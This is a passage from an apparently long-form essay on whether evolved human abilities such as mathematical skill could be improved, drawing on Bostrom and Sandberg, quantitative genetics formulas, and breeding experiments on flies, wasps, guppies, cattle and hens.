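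An evolved ability can fall short of what we want for three reasons. Natural selection may have favoured something other than what we want, which Bostrom and Sandberg call value discordance. The trade-offs may have changed since the ability evolved, so that the old compromise no longer suits us. Or selection may have been unable to produce the change we want. None of these explanations assumes that an engineer can beat evolution at its own task. In Bostrom and Sandberg's example, a mediocre technician who could never design a car can still convert a new BMW into a crude device for collecting rain.

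The fourth step of the argument was that selection usually leaves easy improvements to by-products unmade. Of the three reasons, value discordance is the one that applies to by-products in particular. Changed conditions and the limits of selection could leave room for improvement in any trait, even one that selection strongly favoured.

### When selection favours something else

Bostrom and Sandberg illustrate value discordance with mathematical ability. More of it might help someone find a good job, or might be worth having for the beauty of mathematics, and neither reason has much to do with how many children our ancestors raised. But they do not think this alone justifies enhancing it. If natural selection could have produced a change but didn't, they expect the change to lower fitness somehow, and they want to know how before anyone makes it.

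Sometimes we would gladly accept the drawback. Bostrom and Sandberg imagine a drug that makes people more compassionate. Someone who took it might be less able to threaten retaliation, or might spare an enemy who later returns to fight. These effects would have reduced an ancestor's fitness, but they are much of what we would want from the drug. If nobody can think of a plausible drawback, Bostrom and Sandberg advise caution, because the unknown drawback might be a serious illness that takes years to appear.

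This is slightly too strict. A change with no effect on reproduction would also have failed to spread, and it need not have a hidden drawback. But even a little extra brain tissue uses energy, so it is hard to be sure that a change to the brain is neutral. The advice is therefore still sensible for medicine.

### Selecting for one trait and getting another

Animal and plant breeders have a formula for how much one trait improves when they select for another that is inherited along with it.

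*Multivariate Selection Theory in Primatology* (Lawler and Blomquist, 2010) starts with the simpler case of selection on a single trait. In its example, a population averages 5 feet 8 inches in height, and only people who are at least 6 feet tall have children. These parents average 6 feet 2 inches, which is 6 inches above the population average. Heritability, written $h^2$, is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences of the kind that make children resemble their parents. If the heritability of height is 0.5, the children keep half of their parents' advantage and average 5 feet 11 inches.

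Breeders usually measure the parents' advantage in standard deviations, a standard deviation being the usual measure of how widely a trait varies. The advantage in these units is the selection intensity, $i$. A breeder who keeps the best 38 per cent of her animals as parents has an intensity of about 1, and one who keeps the best 5 per cent has an intensity of about 2. If the trait she wants is $Y$, with standard deviation $s_Y$, then one generation of direct selection improves its average by

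$$R_Y = i\,h_Y^2\,s_Y$$

Now suppose that she chooses the parents by some other trait, $X$. Walsh (2023), in *Selection on Multiple Traits*, derives the effect on $Y$ from breeding values. An animal's breeding value for a trait is the part of the trait that its genes tend to pass on, and breeding values for $X$ have a standard deviation of $h_X s_X$. By the formula above, selection on $X$ raises the average breeding value for $X$ by $i\,h_X^2 s_X$, which is $i\,h_X$ of these standard deviations. If the genetic correlation between the traits is $r$, each standard deviation gained in breeding values for $X$ brings, on average, $r$ standard deviations in breeding values for $Y$. One of those is worth $h_Y s_Y$. So the correlated response, the change in $Y$ from selection on $X$, is

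$$CR_Y = i\,h_X\,h_Y\,r\,s_Y$$

and dividing this by the direct response at the same intensity gives

$$\frac{CR_Y}{R_Y} = \frac{r\,h_X}{h_Y}$$

Suppose $X$ is fitness, with a heritability of 0.1, $Y$ is the ability we want, with a heritability of 0.5, and their genetic correlation is 0.2. Then $h_X$ is about 0.32 and $h_Y$ about 0.71. At a selection intensity of 1, a breeder selecting for the ability itself improves it by 0.5 standard deviations per generation. Selection for fitness at the same intensity improves it by 0.32 × 0.71 × 0.2, or about 0.045 standard deviations, which is 9 per cent as much. A gain of one standard deviation therefore takes the breeder two generations and natural selection about twenty-two.

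Walsh points out that indirect selection on $X$ can improve $Y$ faster than direct selection if $X$ is much more heritable than $Y$ and the two are closely correlated, or if breeders can select much more strongly on $X$. For example, a dairy breeder cannot measure a bull's milk yield. Plant breeders make the same comparison when they decide whether to choose plants by their DNA or grow them and measure the crop. *Development of whole‐genome prediction models to increase the rate of genetic gain*, a study of wheatgrass, also divides by the length of each breeding cycle, since a less accurate method may still produce faster gains if its cycles are shorter.

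Two traits can also be correlated without being genetically correlated. Suppose that $Y$ has a heritability of 0.3, and that parents chosen for their high $X$ are also 5 units above average in $Y$. Walsh shows that $Y$ could rise, fall or stay the same in the next generation, depending on the genetic correlation between $X$ and $Y$, so we can't predict a gain of 1.5 units by multiplying the two numbers. For example, wealthy families might have more surviving children and also teach them arithmetic. Skill at arithmetic would then correlate with reproductive success in every generation, but selection would not improve anyone's inherited ability.

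### How realistic are the numbers?

Nobody has measured the genetic correlation between fitness and mathematical ability in our ancestors, so the 0.2 is only an illustration. We have more evidence about the heritability of fitness. Bolund, Bouwhuis and colleagues (2013), in *Divergent selection on, but no genetic conflict over, female and male timing*, used church records from preindustrial Finland, where the law required the clergy to record every birth, marriage and death. They measured fitness by the number of grandchildren and found a heritability of 0.12 in women and 0.14 in men, close to the 0.1 in the example.

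The heritability of fitness varies a lot among other animals. *Genetic variance in fitness indicates rapid contemporary adaptive evolution in wild animals* (Bonnet, Morrissey and colleagues, 2022) analysed 19 populations of wild birds and mammals, with nearly 250,000 individuals, and found an average heritability of 0.03, with estimates for single populations ranging from almost zero to 0.17. *Lifetime fitness and annual survival are heritable and highly genetically correlated* reports much higher values for female baboons at Amboseli, about 0.25 for the number of surviving offspring. *The quantitative genetics of fitness in a wild seabird* (Moiron, Charmantier and Bouwhuis, 2022) found almost no genetic variation in the lifetime fitness of common terns, though with a wide margin of error.

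The genetic correlation matters more than these differences. The table shows the correlated response as a share of the direct response for an ability with a heritability of 0.5.

| Heritability of fitness | Genetic correlation 0.2 | Genetic correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 (average of Bonnet and colleagues) | 5% | 20% |
| 0.1 (the example) | 9% | 36% |
| 0.25 (baboons) | 14% | 57% |

The right-hand column applies if mathematics is mostly a use of general intelligence and general intelligence greatly helped our ancestors reproduce. Selecting for the ability itself is still faster in that case, but by a much smaller margin.

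The comparison assumes equal intensity, an assumption that needs some care because nobody chooses the intensity of natural selection. When the selected trait is fitness itself, the intensity equals the standard deviation of relative fitness, which is each individual's number of offspring divided by the average. Among the Finns who had children, women averaged 7.7 grandchildren with a standard deviation of 9.5, and men averaged 8.4 with a standard deviation of 9.7. Dividing each standard deviation by its average gives an intensity of about 1.2, so a value of 1 was fairly close.

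If luck makes some individuals much more successful than others, the intensity rises and the heritability falls, and the two effects cancel. Bonnet and colleagues therefore prefer to measure the genetic variance in relative fitness directly. Their average is 0.185, and its square root, 0.43, replaces $i\,h_X$ in the formula. The Finnish figures give almost the same number. With the same heritability and genetic correlation for the ability as before, natural selection would improve the ability by 0.06 standard deviations per generation, or 12 per cent of what the breeder achieves at an intensity of 1.

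### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the average breeding value for one trait rises linearly with the breeding value for the other. It also leaves out mutation, chance and environmental change, and it uses heritabilities and a genetic correlation that selection will alter. Walsh (2016), in *Univariate and Multivariate Selection*, therefore recommends such predictions for only a few generations.

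They fail over longer periods. A gain of 0.045 standard deviations per generation would add up to 45 standard deviations over a thousand generations, or about 25,000 years. Nobody thinks human mathematical ability has risen by anything like that since the last ice age. So the 9 per cent compares two speeds at one moment, and does not measure how far an ability now is from the best attainable.

In the long run, gene variants that improve both fitness and the ability spread until nearly everyone has them. The remaining variation comes more and more from variants that help one and harm the other, or that affect only the ability, so the genetic correlation between fitness and the ability tends to fall. If it reaches zero, natural selection stops improving the ability, even though people still differ in it genetically. A breeder could still improve the ability by 0.5 standard deviations in a generation,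 at first without reducing average fitness. So an ability can stay well short of what direct selection would achieve, however long natural selection continues. Breeding experiments can measure how large these gains are and what harm they eventually do.

Natural selection also acts on many traits at once. The evolutionary geneticist Russell Lande published a version of the formula for this case in 1979:

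$$\Delta\bar{\mathbf z} = \mathbf G\,\boldsymbol\beta$$

Here $\boldsymbol\beta$ lists how strongly selection acts on each trait with the others held fixed, and $\mathbf G$ is a table of the traits' genetic variances and covariances. Lawler and Blomquist point out that a trait can change even if its own entry in $\boldsymbol\beta$ is zero.

The result can differ a good deal from a prediction made one trait at a time. In a crop example from Walsh, the chosen parents have 10 units less oil than average, 10 more protein and 100 more yield. Multiplying each difference by the trait's heritability predicts that protein will rise by 2.7 units in the next generation. Lande's equation predicts 12.3. Direct selection on protein was downwards, but the effects of selection on oil and yield outweighed it. Someone who saw only the rise might well conclude that breeders had selected for protein. People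 could make the same mistake about a mental ability that improved during human evolution.

### When costs and benefits have changed

Most useful traits have drawbacks, and selection tends towards a compromise between the drawbacks and the benefits. If conditions change, the compromise may be out of date.

Let $c$ be the amount that a body invests in some ability, and suppose that each unit adds 4 to fitness but that the cost rises with the square of the investment. Fitness is then

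$$f(c) = 4c - c^2$$

The slope is $4 - 2c$, so fitness is highest at $c = 2$. Halving the fitness penalty changes fitness to $4c - \tfrac{1}{2}c^2$ and the slope to $4 - c$, which moves the peak to $c = 4$.

| Investment, $c$ | Fitness at the old cost | Fitness at half the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 8 |
| 5 | −5 | 7.5 |

An ancestor who invested 4 would have lost everything the ability gained, so people did not evolve to invest that much. Their descendants still invest 2, although 4 would now be better. The peak would also have moved to 4 if the benefit had doubled and the cost had stayed the same.

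Fitness also changes little near its peak, which matters even if conditions have not changed. Under the original conditions, raising the investment from 2 to 2.2 lowers fitness from 4 to 3.96. A person who cared about the ability for its own sake would get 10 per cent more investment in it for a 1 per cent loss of fitness. The loss grows with the square of the distance from the peak, so going from 2 to 3 lowers fitness by 25 per cent. If selection has settled on a compromise, small improvements in what we want may therefore reduce fitness only slightly, while large ones may reduce it a great deal.

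### Brains, food and birth

The brain is Bostrom and Sandberg's main example of a changed compromise. It makes up about 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy. A newborn's brain uses about 60 per cent, so it competes with the mother for food both before and after birth. Bats that hunt in uncluttered places need a lot of food but not much intelligence, and they have relatively small brains.

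Food is now plentiful for most people in rich countries, so they could easily feed a slightly larger brain. If energy use rises in proportion to brain size, a brain 10 per cent larger would need about 40 extra kilocalories a day for someone who eats 2,000, or roughly half a banana. Finding that much extra food could have been a real burden in a hungry season.

Birth sets another limit. Walking upright restricts the shape of the pelvis, so a baby with too large a head could get stuck, and without surgery this could kill both the baby and its mother. Caesarean sections partly remove the restriction. Human brains could instead have done more of their growing after birth, but Bostrom and Sandberg think that a longer period of immaturity would have been much riskier for our ancestors than it is now. (Anthropologists disagree about how much of the limit comes from the pelvis and how much from the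 energy that a pregnant woman can supply.)

Bostrom and Sandberg suggest that it might therefore be possible to improve thinking by slightly increasing brain growth in the womb or prolonging it in infancy. This is a reason to look for such treatments, but it is far from showing that they would work. They give a correlation of 0.33 between brain size and cognitive capacity, and Bostrom and colleagues put it at about 0.4 in their revision, so brain size is associated with only a tenth to a sixth of the variation in cognitive capacity. Nobody knows whether the burden of a larger brain has halved, so the example with $c$ shows only which way the best compromise should have moved.

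Stimulants such as caffeine and modafinil, which keep people awake, show how easily this reasoning can go wrong. Sleep may have evolved to save energy, which we no longer need to do, but it also has other functions that scientists do not understand well. If those functions are the reason we sleep as much as we do, plentiful food does not make it safe to sleep less. Bostrom and Sandberg accept a changed trade-off as an answer only if someone can identify the original trade-off.

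### New demands on old abilities

Demands on the mind have changed as well as resources. Bostrom and Sandberg say hunter-gatherers seem to have needed to count only to five or ten, whereas many jobs now require statistics or calculus. Noticing things at the edge of vision once warned people of predators, but now it mostly distracts someone reading a spreadsheet.

Bostrom and colleagues were discussing such demands when they suggested that fairly minor changes to the brain might greatly improve ability in formal mathematics. These changes might come from altering genes in embryos, and they expect that other abilities could get worse as a result. For example, more of the cortex might handle symbols and less of it might handle smells, movement or finding one's way by landmarks. They think many people would now be better off with this exchange. They say only that it "would not be surprising"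 if such changes existed, and they do not name one.

The case depends on value discordance at least as much as on new demands. The level of mathematical ability that maximizes fitness would change only if the ability led people to have more children. It now mostly brings better pay and more interesting work, and Bostrom and Sandberg note that in many modern societies people with higher IQs have fewer children. So the new demand has changed what we want from a brain, but it may not have changed what natural selection favours.

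### What natural selection could not do

Selection cannot favour a variant that never arises, and there are some things living cells cannot make. Genes code for proteins, and proteins work in water with fairly weak chemical forces. According to Bostrom and Sandberg, adding a pair of carbon atoms to the surface of a diamond takes about twenty times the energy that drives most reactions in a cell, so it is unsurprising that teeth do not have diamond enamel. Some bacteria make microscopic metal crystals but cannot join them into a solid piece. Cells also cannot make fast silicon chips, which might have been very useful to a brain.

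The lack of a material explains the lack of an ability only if there was no other way to get that ability. Evolution could not make a titanium skeleton, but this does not explain why our bones are no stronger, because evolution might have produced stronger bone instead. Similarly, a calculator is fast partly because of its silicon, but if Moravec is right about what rewired neurons could do, the lack of silicon in our brains is not the main reason that people find long multiplication hard.

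Natural selection also has no foresight. Suppose each of two mutations lowers fitness by 1 per cent on its own, but the two together raise it by 5 per cent. Selection tends to remove each one while it is rare, usually before both occur in the same individual. An engineer who knew about the combination could introduce both at once. Biologists call the population's position a local optimum, because every small change lowers fitness even though some larger change would raise it.

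The human appendix may be stuck in this way. It has some limited use in the immune system, but it easily becomes infected, and before surgery and antibiotics appendicitis could easily be fatal, often to young people. Our ancestors might have done better without an appendix. But people whose genes give them a smaller one are more likely to get appendicitis, so selection could not shrink it gradually. It would have had to disappear in one step. Surgeons can remove it in an hour or so. (Bostrom and colleagues present this only as a plausible story.)

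AI developers can also run into local optima, since gradient descent moves in small steps too. Unlike natural selection, they can restart training from a different point or redesign the network.

Even a change that selection favours takes time to spread. If a new variant has an advantage of 0.1 per cent, the ratio of individuals with it to those without it grows by a factor of 1.001 in each generation. Going from one individual in 10,000 to half the population then takes about 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years at 25 years each. With an advantage of 10 per cent, it takes fewer than 100 generations. Bostrom and Sandberg give the 9,200 figure for a recessive mutation, but it fits one that already helps in a single copy. A recessive mutation helps only people who inherit two copies, and hardly anyone does while it is rare. With a 0.1 per cent advantage, it would need about ten million generations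 to spread as far in a large population that mates at random.

Adults' ability to digest milk is a recent example of such a lag. Selection has favoured it in some populations for 5,000 to 10,000 years, since people began to keep dairy animals, and Bostrom and colleagues estimate that about 35 per cent of the world's adults now have it. Adults who lack it can take the missing enzyme as a pill. Selection has had even less time to act on reading.

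### Does the challenge assume too much?

The philosophers Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan objected that the challenge treats evolution as a much better designer than it is. Bostrom and colleagues reply that this mistake would only make people too careful. Someone who overrates evolution will reject some treatments that would have worked, but can be more confident in any treatment that still passes.

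The reply deals with only one of the ways to go wrong. A treatment passes the test if somebody has a plausible account of why our ancestors did not evolve the change. Plausible accounts are easy to produce, as Barash's explanation of the jealous bluebirds showed, and a false one lets through a treatment that should have failed. Bostrom and colleagues say that their test should supplement clinical trials and knowledge of how the body works, not replace them. They also warn against concluding too quickly that evolution could not do something, because it has often achieved with primitive means what we cannot with the best technology.

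### Senses that approach physical limits

The best evidence for that warning comes from the senses. In 1942 Selig Hecht, Simon Shlaer and Maurice Pirenne, at Columbia University, measured the faintest flash of light a person can see. After their eyes had adjusted to the dark, observers reported whether they saw very brief flashes of blue-green light. They could usually see a flash when between 54 and 148 photons, the smallest units of light, reached the eye. The researchers calculated that the rods, the cells we use to see in dim light, absorbed only about 5 to 14 of these photons.

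The flash fell on an area with about 500 rods. If seven photons land at random among 500 rods, the chance that any rod catches two of them is only about 4 per cent. So the rods that responded must almost always have been responding to a single photon, which is the least light any detector can respond to. Later researchers recorded the electrical response of individual rods to single photons, first in toads. Hearing is also very sensitive. The faintest sounds that people can hear move the eardrum by less than the width of an atom.

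The eye as a whole is further from perfect. About nine tenths of the photons in the experiment never triggered a rod, because they bounced off the eye, were lost on the way through it, or passed between or through the rods. In a human eye, the nerve fibres run in front of the cells that detect light and leave through a gap in them, which creates a blind spot. An octopus has no blind spot because its fibres run behind those cells. The human arrangement looks like another local optimum, since moving the fibres would mean rebuilding the retina, and each small step on the way would probably make sight worse.

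Even so, evolution designed rods very well, whatever the appendix might suggest about its ability. Selection for seeing in dim light went on for a very long time, and many small improvements were available along the way. Selection reached a physical limit despite local optima and slow spread. Evolution's incapacity is therefore a weak general reason to expect easy improvements.

People can see a few photons but struggle to multiply two four-digit numbers, as we would expect if the selection criterion matters a great deal. But this is not a clean test, because sight has also had far longer to improve than anything people do with numbers. We can also compare a rod cell with the known physical limit on detecting light, but nobody knows how good at mathematics a brain of human size could be, so we cannot similarly measure how far ours falls short.

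## Breeding animals for learning, brain size or yield

The most direct way to test the argument is to breed animals for an ability and see how much it improves and what else changes. Biologists have done this with learning in several animals, and farmers have done it with milk and eggs for much longer. If an ability improves within a few generations, the population must already have had useful genetic variation, so natural selection could have improved it too. Either the improvement brought too little benefit in the wild or its drawbacks were too great. Kawecki frames the question this way for fruit flies in *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning*, and experiments on them give the clearest answer.

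### Fruit flies

*Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster* (Mery, 2003) describes an experiment that began with 2,000 flies caught in Basel. Mery and Kawecki kept eight selected populations and eight control populations, with 150 adults in each generation. They gave the selected flies two jellies to lay eggs on, one made with orange juice and the other with pineapple juice. For three hours, one of the jellies also contained bitter quinine. The researchers then replaced both with jellies without quinine. Flies cannot smell quinine, so to avoid the fruit that had contained it, they had to remember which one had tasted bitter. Three to six hours after removing the quinine, the researchers collected eggs from the other fruit and bred the next generation from 250 of them. They switched the bitter fruit every generation, so an inborn liking for orange would not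 have helped for long.

At the start, the flies showed no sign of learning in this test. From about the fifteenth generation, the selected flies consistently laid more of their eggs on the right fruit than the controls. The controls still showed no detectable learning in this test at generation 46, although with enough training they could do as well as the selected flies. The selected flies needed less training and remembered longer. They still avoided the bitter fruit three hours after training, while the controls lost most of their preference within an hour.

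The selected flies learned better with apple and tomato as well as with orange and pineapple. They also did better in a quite different test, where they had to avoid a smell that had been paired with violent shaking, and they remembered the pairing better a day later. So selecting for one narrow task improved a fairly general ability to learn what to avoid.

Breeding rats to do well in one maze largely improved their performance in that maze, and did not make them better at every task. From the 1920s, the psychologist Robert Tryon bred one line of rats that made few errors in a maze with a food reward and another that made many. Within about seven generations, the two lines hardly overlapped. When the psychologist L. V. Searle later tested their descendants on a wider range of tasks, the "maze-bright" rats did better than the "maze-dull" ones on some and worse on others, and the two lines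 seemed to differ in motivation as well as learning.

Direct selection can also fail. Kawecki reports that an attempt to breed flies better at avoiding a smell paired with shaking produced no improvement, even though selection on egg-laying had improved flies at much the same task. Perhaps the flies' choices in the shaking test were too erratic to show which ones learned best. In that case, according to the breeders' formula, indirect selection can work better than direct selection.

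### What better learning cost the flies

With plenty of food, the larvae of the selected flies survived and developed as well as the controls, but they did worse when food was scarce. Mery and Kawecki put eggs from each population into vials with larvae of a white-eyed strain, and provided so little food that fewer than half of the larvae could become adults. Control flies made up about 80 per cent of the survivors in their vials, and selected flies about 55 per cent in theirs. The researchers crossed the selected populations with one another to test whether inbreeding had caused the difference, and found that it had not.

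*Learning ability and longevity* (Burger, Kolß and colleagues, 2008) reports that flies bred for better learning lived 15 per cent less long than controls on average. In the same paper, flies from a separate experiment that had selected for long life learned almost 40 per cent worse than their own controls when young, though the difference disappeared with age. Since selection for either learning or long life reduced the other, some of the same genes probably affect both. *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress* (Kolss and Kawecki, 2008) reports that flies that had adapted to very poor food over many generations survived better on it but learned worse as adults.

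Kawecki thinks the shorter life matters little in nature, because wild flies rarely live long enough to show signs of ageing. Competition between larvae probably matters much more. If so, wild flies learn no better than they do partly because the variants that would improve their learning would also leave more of their offspring hungry. This is value discordance, since the experimenters wanted learning and natural selection favoured surviving larvae. It is also a compromise that changes with conditions. Flies in a laboratory with ample food can learn better without most of the penalty, much as Bostrom and Sandberg suggest that well-fed people could support larger brains.

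Other evidence also indicates that useful variation existed before selection began. Nepoux, Babin and colleagues (2015), in *Quantitative genetics of learning ability and resistance to stress in Drosophila melanogaster*, crossed twelve inbred lines from a natural population and found inherited differences in learning between them. But these studies show only that flies could improve from where they started. Flies that learn well for flies still learn much less than bees do, and a few dozen generations of selection are too few to show how far the improvement could go.

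### Parasitoid wasps

Better learning may have much smaller drawbacks for some animals. In *What are the costs of learning?*, Liefting, Rohmann and colleagues (2019) studied a small wasp that lays its eggs in fly pupae. In an earlier experiment, researchers let female wasps feed on pupae for an hour on blue or yellow paper. The next day they released the wasps, ten at a time, into a T-shaped maze with one colour in each arm. They bred four lines from the wasps that learned well and four from wasps chosen at random.

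Over ten generations, the selected wasps' score rose from 23 to 34, where 0 means no learning and 100 means that every wasp chose correctly. The share of wasps that chose the right colour rose from about 62 to about 67 per cent. Scores varied a good deal between generations, so comparisons between lines tested at the same time are safer. At generation 32, lines that the researchers had continued to select occasionally scored 25 points higher than the controls.

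The selected wasps had as much fat as the controls, were about the same size, and produced as many eggs and offspring. The researchers found no clear difference in lifespan, with 160 wasps in each group. But their best estimate was that the selected wasps had a 22 per cent higher risk of death at any given time, with a plausible range from 12 per cent lower to 69 per cent higher, so they could have missed a harmful effect about as large as the one in flies.

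After generation 10, Liefting and colleagues stopped selecting one set of lines and selected another set only once every six or seven generations. By generation 32, the first set still scored 17 points above the controls, but 8.5 points below the second set. The researchers concluded that learning slowly returns to its old level without selection, which suggests that better learning carries a small disadvantage. That is a reasonable reading, but the occasional selection may have raised the second set further, which would produce the same gap even if the first set had lost nothing.

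If faster learning really burdens the body only slightly, then it probably brought wild wasps little benefit and may even have harmed them. A wasp that forms a firm preference after one good meal may keep searching in the wrong places if that meal was a fluke. Liefting and colleagues suspect that such mistakes are the real drawback of fast learning. Their laboratory tests would not have revealed this, because the colour that the wasps learned to prefer was always the one that had come with food.

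### Guppies with larger brains

The biologists Alexander Kotrschal, Niclas Kolm and their colleagues selected guppies for brain size rather than learning. A guppy's brain can be weighed only after death, so they let each pair produce at least two broods before killing the parents and weighing their brains. They then ranked the pairs by brain size relative to body length to decide which offspring to breed. *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, 2015) describes the design. The researchers started with three populations of 75 pairs, descended from wild fish in Trinidad, and bred a large-brained and a small-brained line from each population.

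After two generations, guppies bred for large brains and guppies bred for small brains differed by 9 per cent in relative brain size. *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes* (Marhounová, Kotrschal and colleagues, 2019) found that by the fifth generation, the large-brained females had brains about 15 per cent heavier than the small-brained females did, with about 12 per cent more neurons. All three populations responded quickly and in the same direction. *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish* takes this as a sign that the variation was already present in the original fish. So a lack of variation does not explain the brain size of wild guppies.

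The larger brains had drawbacks. By the second generation, large-brained fish had fewer offspring than small-brained fish, and their guts were smaller, by 8 per cent in females and 20 per cent in males. The researchers found no sign that the fish made up for a smaller gut by eating more or digesting their food better, although they had only twelve pooled samples for digestion and could have missed a moderate difference. Large-brained females also grew more slowly in their first ten weeks, when being small can be dangerous for a guppy, but adults of both kinds were the same size at two years.

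Some of the side effects were not obviously harmful. *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* links larger brains to more pronounced sexual traits, and Kotrschal, Lievens and colleagues (2014) found a genetic link between larger brains and a more "proactive", or bolder, personality. The anthropologist Leslie Aiello helped develop the idea that large brains evolve alongside reductions in other organs that use a lot of energy, such as the gut. In the National Geographic article *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, she said she was wary of extending the result beyond guppies because different species seem to make different trade-offs for large brains.

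### Did the larger brains make guppies smarter?

In the first test, the researchers put a card with two symbols on one side of a tank and a card with four on the other, and fed each fish only beside the number it was supposed to learn. They later showed each fish the cards without food and recorded which side it swam to first. Large-brained females chose correctly more often than small-brained females.

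The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe doubted that this showed better learning. They suggested that the small-brained fish might not have eaten during training and so had nothing to learn from, or that the large-brained fish might have been hungrier, paid more attention to what they saw, or liked cards with four symbols. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013), in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*, replied that every fish must have eaten during training, because the fish got no other food. The researchers had also tested untrained fish from the same lines and found no significant preference for either number of symbols.

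The reply about eating is convincing, but the one about preferences is weaker. It relies on a clear difference among trained fish and no clear difference among untrained fish. The untrained fish may have had a similar preference that was slightly too weak to detect, so the researchers would have to compare the two differences directly to show an effect of training. The replies also did not rule out differences in motivation. The later finding about personality makes this concern more serious, because a bolder fish may explore more and find food sooner without being any better at learning.

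Later tests helped more than the replies did, because they used different tasks and rewards. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014), in *A larger brain confers a benefit*, had males find their way through a maze to a female, and the large-brained males learned the route faster. Marhounová and colleagues list further advantages in choosing mates and avoiding predators, and mention that the lines did not differ in how sharply they saw. A liking for the number four, or any other single quirk, is unlikely to explain all of these results, though boldness might explain some of them.

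In the hardest test, Boussard, Buechel and colleagues (2020), in *Brain size does not predict learning strategies*, trained 96 large-brained and small-brained female guppies to find food under either a red disc or a yellow one. After thirty trials they moved the food to the other colour, and they did this ten times. An animal that works out the rule should switch faster each time, because it needs only one mistake to learn that the food has moved. Neither group worked out the rule. Both made more errors as the reversals went on, and on the last day of the final reversal the large-brained fish were right 68 per cent of the time and the small-brained fish 63 per cent.

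The large-brained fish learned faster within each reversal but did worse on the first trial after most switches. The researchers attribute the poor first trials to better memory, since a fish that remembers where the food had been will look there first. So a brain about 15 per cent larger seems to have made guppies somewhat better at what they could already do, without giving them a new way of learning.

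Two features of the experiment limit what it implies for the argument. The researchers bred guppies for large brains and for small ones but kept no unselected line for comparison, so part of the gap may come from the small-brained fish learning worse than wild guppies. They also selected for brain size, which is a proxy for learning. Breeding from the fish that did best on the number test might have produced a larger gain in numerical ability with less reduction in gut size.

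### Cows and hens

Farmers have bred animals for the traits they want on a much larger scale. The average American dairy cow gave about 2,400 kilograms of milk a year in 1950 and now gives more than 10,000. Better feed and care explain part of the rise, but geneticists attribute around half or more of it to breeding. Cows also became harder to get pregnant. About two thirds of inseminations in American herds succeeded in the early 1950s, but only about 40 per cent did by the late 1990s. Larger herds and changes in management contributed to the decline, but so did breeding, because the gene variants that raise milk yield tend to lower fertility.

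Breeders could counter the decline in fertility once they noticed it. In 2003 American geneticists added the fertility of a bull's daughters to the index that farmers use to choose bulls, and the genetic decline levelled off and later reversed. Norwegian breeders had selected for fertility and disease resistance since the 1970s, and they raised yields without the same decline in fertility. Breeders could improve both milk yield and fertility despite the unfavourable genetic correlation between them, but they had to measure fertility and accept slower progress on milk.

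A selection criterion can also go wrong when an animal's score depends on its neighbours. Hens in a shared cage peck one another, sometimes to death, and a hen may lay more eggs partly because she keeps the others away from the food. A farmer who breeds from the best individual layers may therefore produce more aggressive hens. In the 1980s the geneticist William Muir, at Purdue University, instead housed sisters and half-sisters in the same cage and kept or rejected each family according to how the group performed.

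Annual deaths in Muir's selected line fell from 68 per cent in the second generation to 9 per cent in the third, and yearly production rose from 91 to 237 eggs per hen originally caged. Most of this increase came from better survival, since the average hen lived for 348 days of the year instead of 169, while eggs per day of life rose by about 30 per cent. Differences between years may also explain part of such a large fall in deaths within one generation.

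Muir and James Craig later compared these hens with a commercial strain that breeders had developed by choosing the best individual layers. They kept the birds twelve to a cage with untrimmed beaks. Over roughly a year, 89 per cent of the commercial hens died, compared with 54 per cent of unselected hens and 20 per cent of hens from Muir's line. The commercial strain had different ancestors, so the difference in deaths may not be due only to how the birds were selected. But the result makes sense for the same reason that hawks spread among doves. Selection on individuals, unlike selection on groups, rewards a hen for eggs she gains at her neighbours' expense.

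Both criteria could be described as "more eggs", so the importance of choosing between them might not have been obvious to someone who had not watched the cages. An engineer has an advantage over natural selection in being able to choose a criterion, but selecting for the ability itself can be harder than it sounds.

### Selection on people today

Nobody has bred people for mathematics, but researchers can track which genetic variants are becoming more or less common. They use a polygenic score, which adds up many thousands of variants, each weighted by how strongly it is associated with a trait in a large sample. In *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment* (2017), Augustine Kong and colleagues calculated such a score for years of schooling in 109,120 Icelanders. People with higher scores had fewer children and had them later, and the link was stronger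 in women. It remained among people with the same amount of schooling, so it was not only due to students delaying having children.

Among Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990, the average score fell by about 0.01 standard deviations per decade, or roughly 0.03 per generation. The breeder in the earlier example might gain half a standard deviation per generation. Kong and colleagues estimated that the full genetic component could be falling two or three times as fast as the score, which captures only part of it. Icelanders still received far more schooling at the end of that period than at the start, because changes in society had a much larger effect than changes in genes.

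In *Human capital mediates natural selection in contemporary humans* (2022), David Hugh-Jones and Abdel Abdellaoui found a similar pattern in Britain. They examined 33 polygenic scores in UK Biobank, a large health study of volunteers. Scores associated with more education and higher earnings tended to be associated with fewer children, especially among people with low incomes or little schooling. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui proposed that this happens because people who could earn more at work give up more income when they spend time on children.

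These findings illustrate value discordance in a living population, since many people want more education for themselves and their children while selection slightly disfavours the variants associated with it. But years of schooling are a poor measure of mathematical ability, and also reflect health, personality and money. The scores also partly measure upbringing. In 2018 Kong and colleagues showed that variants which parents carried but did *not* pass on still predicted how long their children stayed in school, with about 30 per cent of the effect of the variants they did pass on. And we cannot infer which way selection acted on our ancestors from a trend over a few generations in rich countries with contraception and paid work for women.

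## Reading, arithmetic and logic in the human brain

Natural selection probably never favoured reading, exact arithmetic or formal logic for their own sake. People invented writing about 5,000 years ago, and most people could not read until the last century or two. Exact sums with large numbers are about as recent, and few of our ancestors probably needed to check whether an argument was formally valid. If these skills depend on parts of the brain that selection shaped for other tasks, people should make some mistakes that would have been harmless, or even useful, in those older tasks.

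A mistake may come from bad tuning, from a limit that any brain has, since neurons are slow and noisy, or from a reasonable way to save effort. The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths call the study of such savings *resource-rational analysis*. They work out which method of thinking best balances benefit against time and effort, and then compare it with what people do. The cause of a mistake matters because direct selection for an ability is likely to bring easy gains where the brain is badly tuned for it, but smaller gains where the brain is near a limit or where better answers take more work.

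### A place in the brain for letters

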